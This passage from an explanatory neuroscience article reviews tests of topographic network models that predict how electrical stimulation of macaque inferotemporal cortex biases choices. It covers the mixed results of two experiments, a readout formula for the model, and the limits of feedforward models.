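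In the simulated version, the model chose the end picture whose activity pattern in the deepest layer was more similar to the sample's. Because the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, the researchers averaged over 30 sequences per site to get a smooth psychometric curve. The predicted effect was the change in the area under this curve when they switched on the simulated current. They tested the site and sequence combinations with the largest predicted effects in the monkeys.

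### Two experiments with different results

The experimenters spaced the candidate electrodes at least 1.6 millimetres apart in the first experiment, but reduced this minimum to 1.2 millimetres in the second to have more sites to choose from. The second experiment included only one monkey, because the signals in the other had deteriorated too much. Even in the remaining monkey, the number of tested sites fell from 13 to 9.

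| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | Two | One |
| Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | 0.53 overall (0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Average shift in the predicted direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

The correlation of 0.09 comes from the preprint of the study by Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025).

In the first experiment, the model's predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation in the monkeys' shifts, but the current did not reliably move choices in the predicted direction on average. Both results can be true. If the predicted shifts at three sites were 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and the observed shifts were −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the correlation would be perfect although the average observed shift was zero. The model would have ranked the sites correctly but predicted the wrong direction at one and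 greatly overestimated the shift at all three. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to overestimate the effect.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlation run from 0.20 to 0.89 in one monkey and from 0.16 to 0.85 in the other. The second experiment tested nine sites and found a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from about −0.6 to 0.7. That interval includes 0.53, so the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the site-by-site predictions. Testing only the sites with the largest predicted effects may have made a correlation harder to detect, because it narrowed the range of the predictions.

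Mehrer and colleagues mainly blame failing implants. Between February and June 2025, the recordings became significantly less reliable on 735 of 1,024 channels in the first monkey. Their explanation is plausible, since noisier recordings would lead to worse images and a less accurate match between the model and the grid. But the neurons near the electrodes seem to have kept much of their tuning, since a mapping from model to cortex fitted to the February recordings predicted the June responses as well as one fitted in June.

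The researchers have since removed the implants from both monkeys, so they could not run a comparison with randomly chosen sites and images. This matters most for the second experiment, in which the pictures varied along each site's own tuning. Papale and colleagues had already reported that such tuning predicts how stimulation biases a monkey's choices, so stimulating any well-tuned electrode with its own sequence might have produced the same average shift, even without the topographic model. The correlation in the first experiment is better evidence for the model, because it concerns differences between combinations that all came from the same procedure. One could test whether the model improves on selectivity by comparing its predictions with those of the simple score that the researchers used to rank the sequences.

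Mehrer and colleagues also used image generators to visualize the effects of simulated stimulation. Stimulating a face-selective site in the model sometimes turned part of a picture into a face. For example, a cat's tail became a second face, and a fruit became a human face. Stimulating sites with little face selectivity did not reliably do this. The pictures resemble the illusory faces that Schalk and colleagues' patient described, but the examples used simulated currents of up to 1,000 microamperes, 20 times the current used in the monkeys. The pictures also depend on a decoder that had learned to turn activity into images, and such a decoder will tend to produce a face whenever face units become more active, whether or not an animal would see one.

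### What the models add to a map of selectivity

A map of selectivity shows which preferences lie near an electrode. To predict a choice, one also needs a readout, and the model supplies one by comparing the sample with the two end pictures. Suppose it measures similarity by multiplying the activity of each unit in the two patterns and adding up the products. If unit $i$ responds with $a_i$ to the first end picture and $b_i$ to the last, adding $\Delta r_i$ to its activity changes the evidence for the last picture by

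$$\Delta S = \sum_i \Delta r_i\,(b_i - a_i)$$

This is the readout formula from the toy system, with a weight of $b_i - a_i$ for each unit.

Suppose a current adds 10 to a unit at the electrode tip and 3.7 to a neighbour one space constant away. The unit at the tip responds with 8 to the last picture and 2 to the first, so its weight is 6. The neighbour responds with 3 and 7, so its weight is −4. The total change is 10 × 6 − 3.7 × 4, or about 45. If the neighbour had the opposite preference, the change would be about 75. A different pair of end pictures could change both weights without any change in either unit's tuning. The model can therefore predict that a site affects one choice and not another, which a single selectivity index cannot do. This fits Rajalingham and DiCarlo's finding that silencing a site mainly impaired choices between objects that its neurons could distinguish.

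But in this readout, tuning determines the weight. Every unit that responds differently to the two pictures has a nonzero weight, so none can be like unit A, which had clear tuning but no influence. The model would also make the same prediction for any two monkeys with identical tuning. That prediction may be wrong, since two of DeAngelis and Newsome's monkeys seemed to ignore strongly disparity-tuned columns in MT and the third did not. The model's weights also stay fixed after training, so it could not have predicted that learning a new depth task would make MT dispensable for an old one. Fitting a separate readout to each animal's choices without stimulation, then testing it with stimulation, might capture some of these differences.

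The networks also process pictures in one direction only, from early layers to late ones. Margalit and colleagues found that stimulating a face patch in one layer activated a face patch in the next, much as stimulating one patch activates others in monkeys. But without connections back to earlier layers or between units within a layer, the networks cannot reproduce the loss of face selectivity in the middle patches that Liu, Behrmann and colleagues found after silencing the anterior patches.

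These models also do not represent changes over time, whereas a neuron's firing in IT rises and then declines while a picture is still on the screen. *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* describes an experiment on whether this decline comes from fatigue within the neuron or from suppression by other neurons. The experimenters excited a small region of IT with 200-millisecond pulses of light and fitted a network with adjustable fatigue to the recorded neurons. If other neurons cause much of the decline, current at one site could also suppress nearby neurons. A perturbation module that only adds activity would then wrongly predict an increase in some of those neurons.
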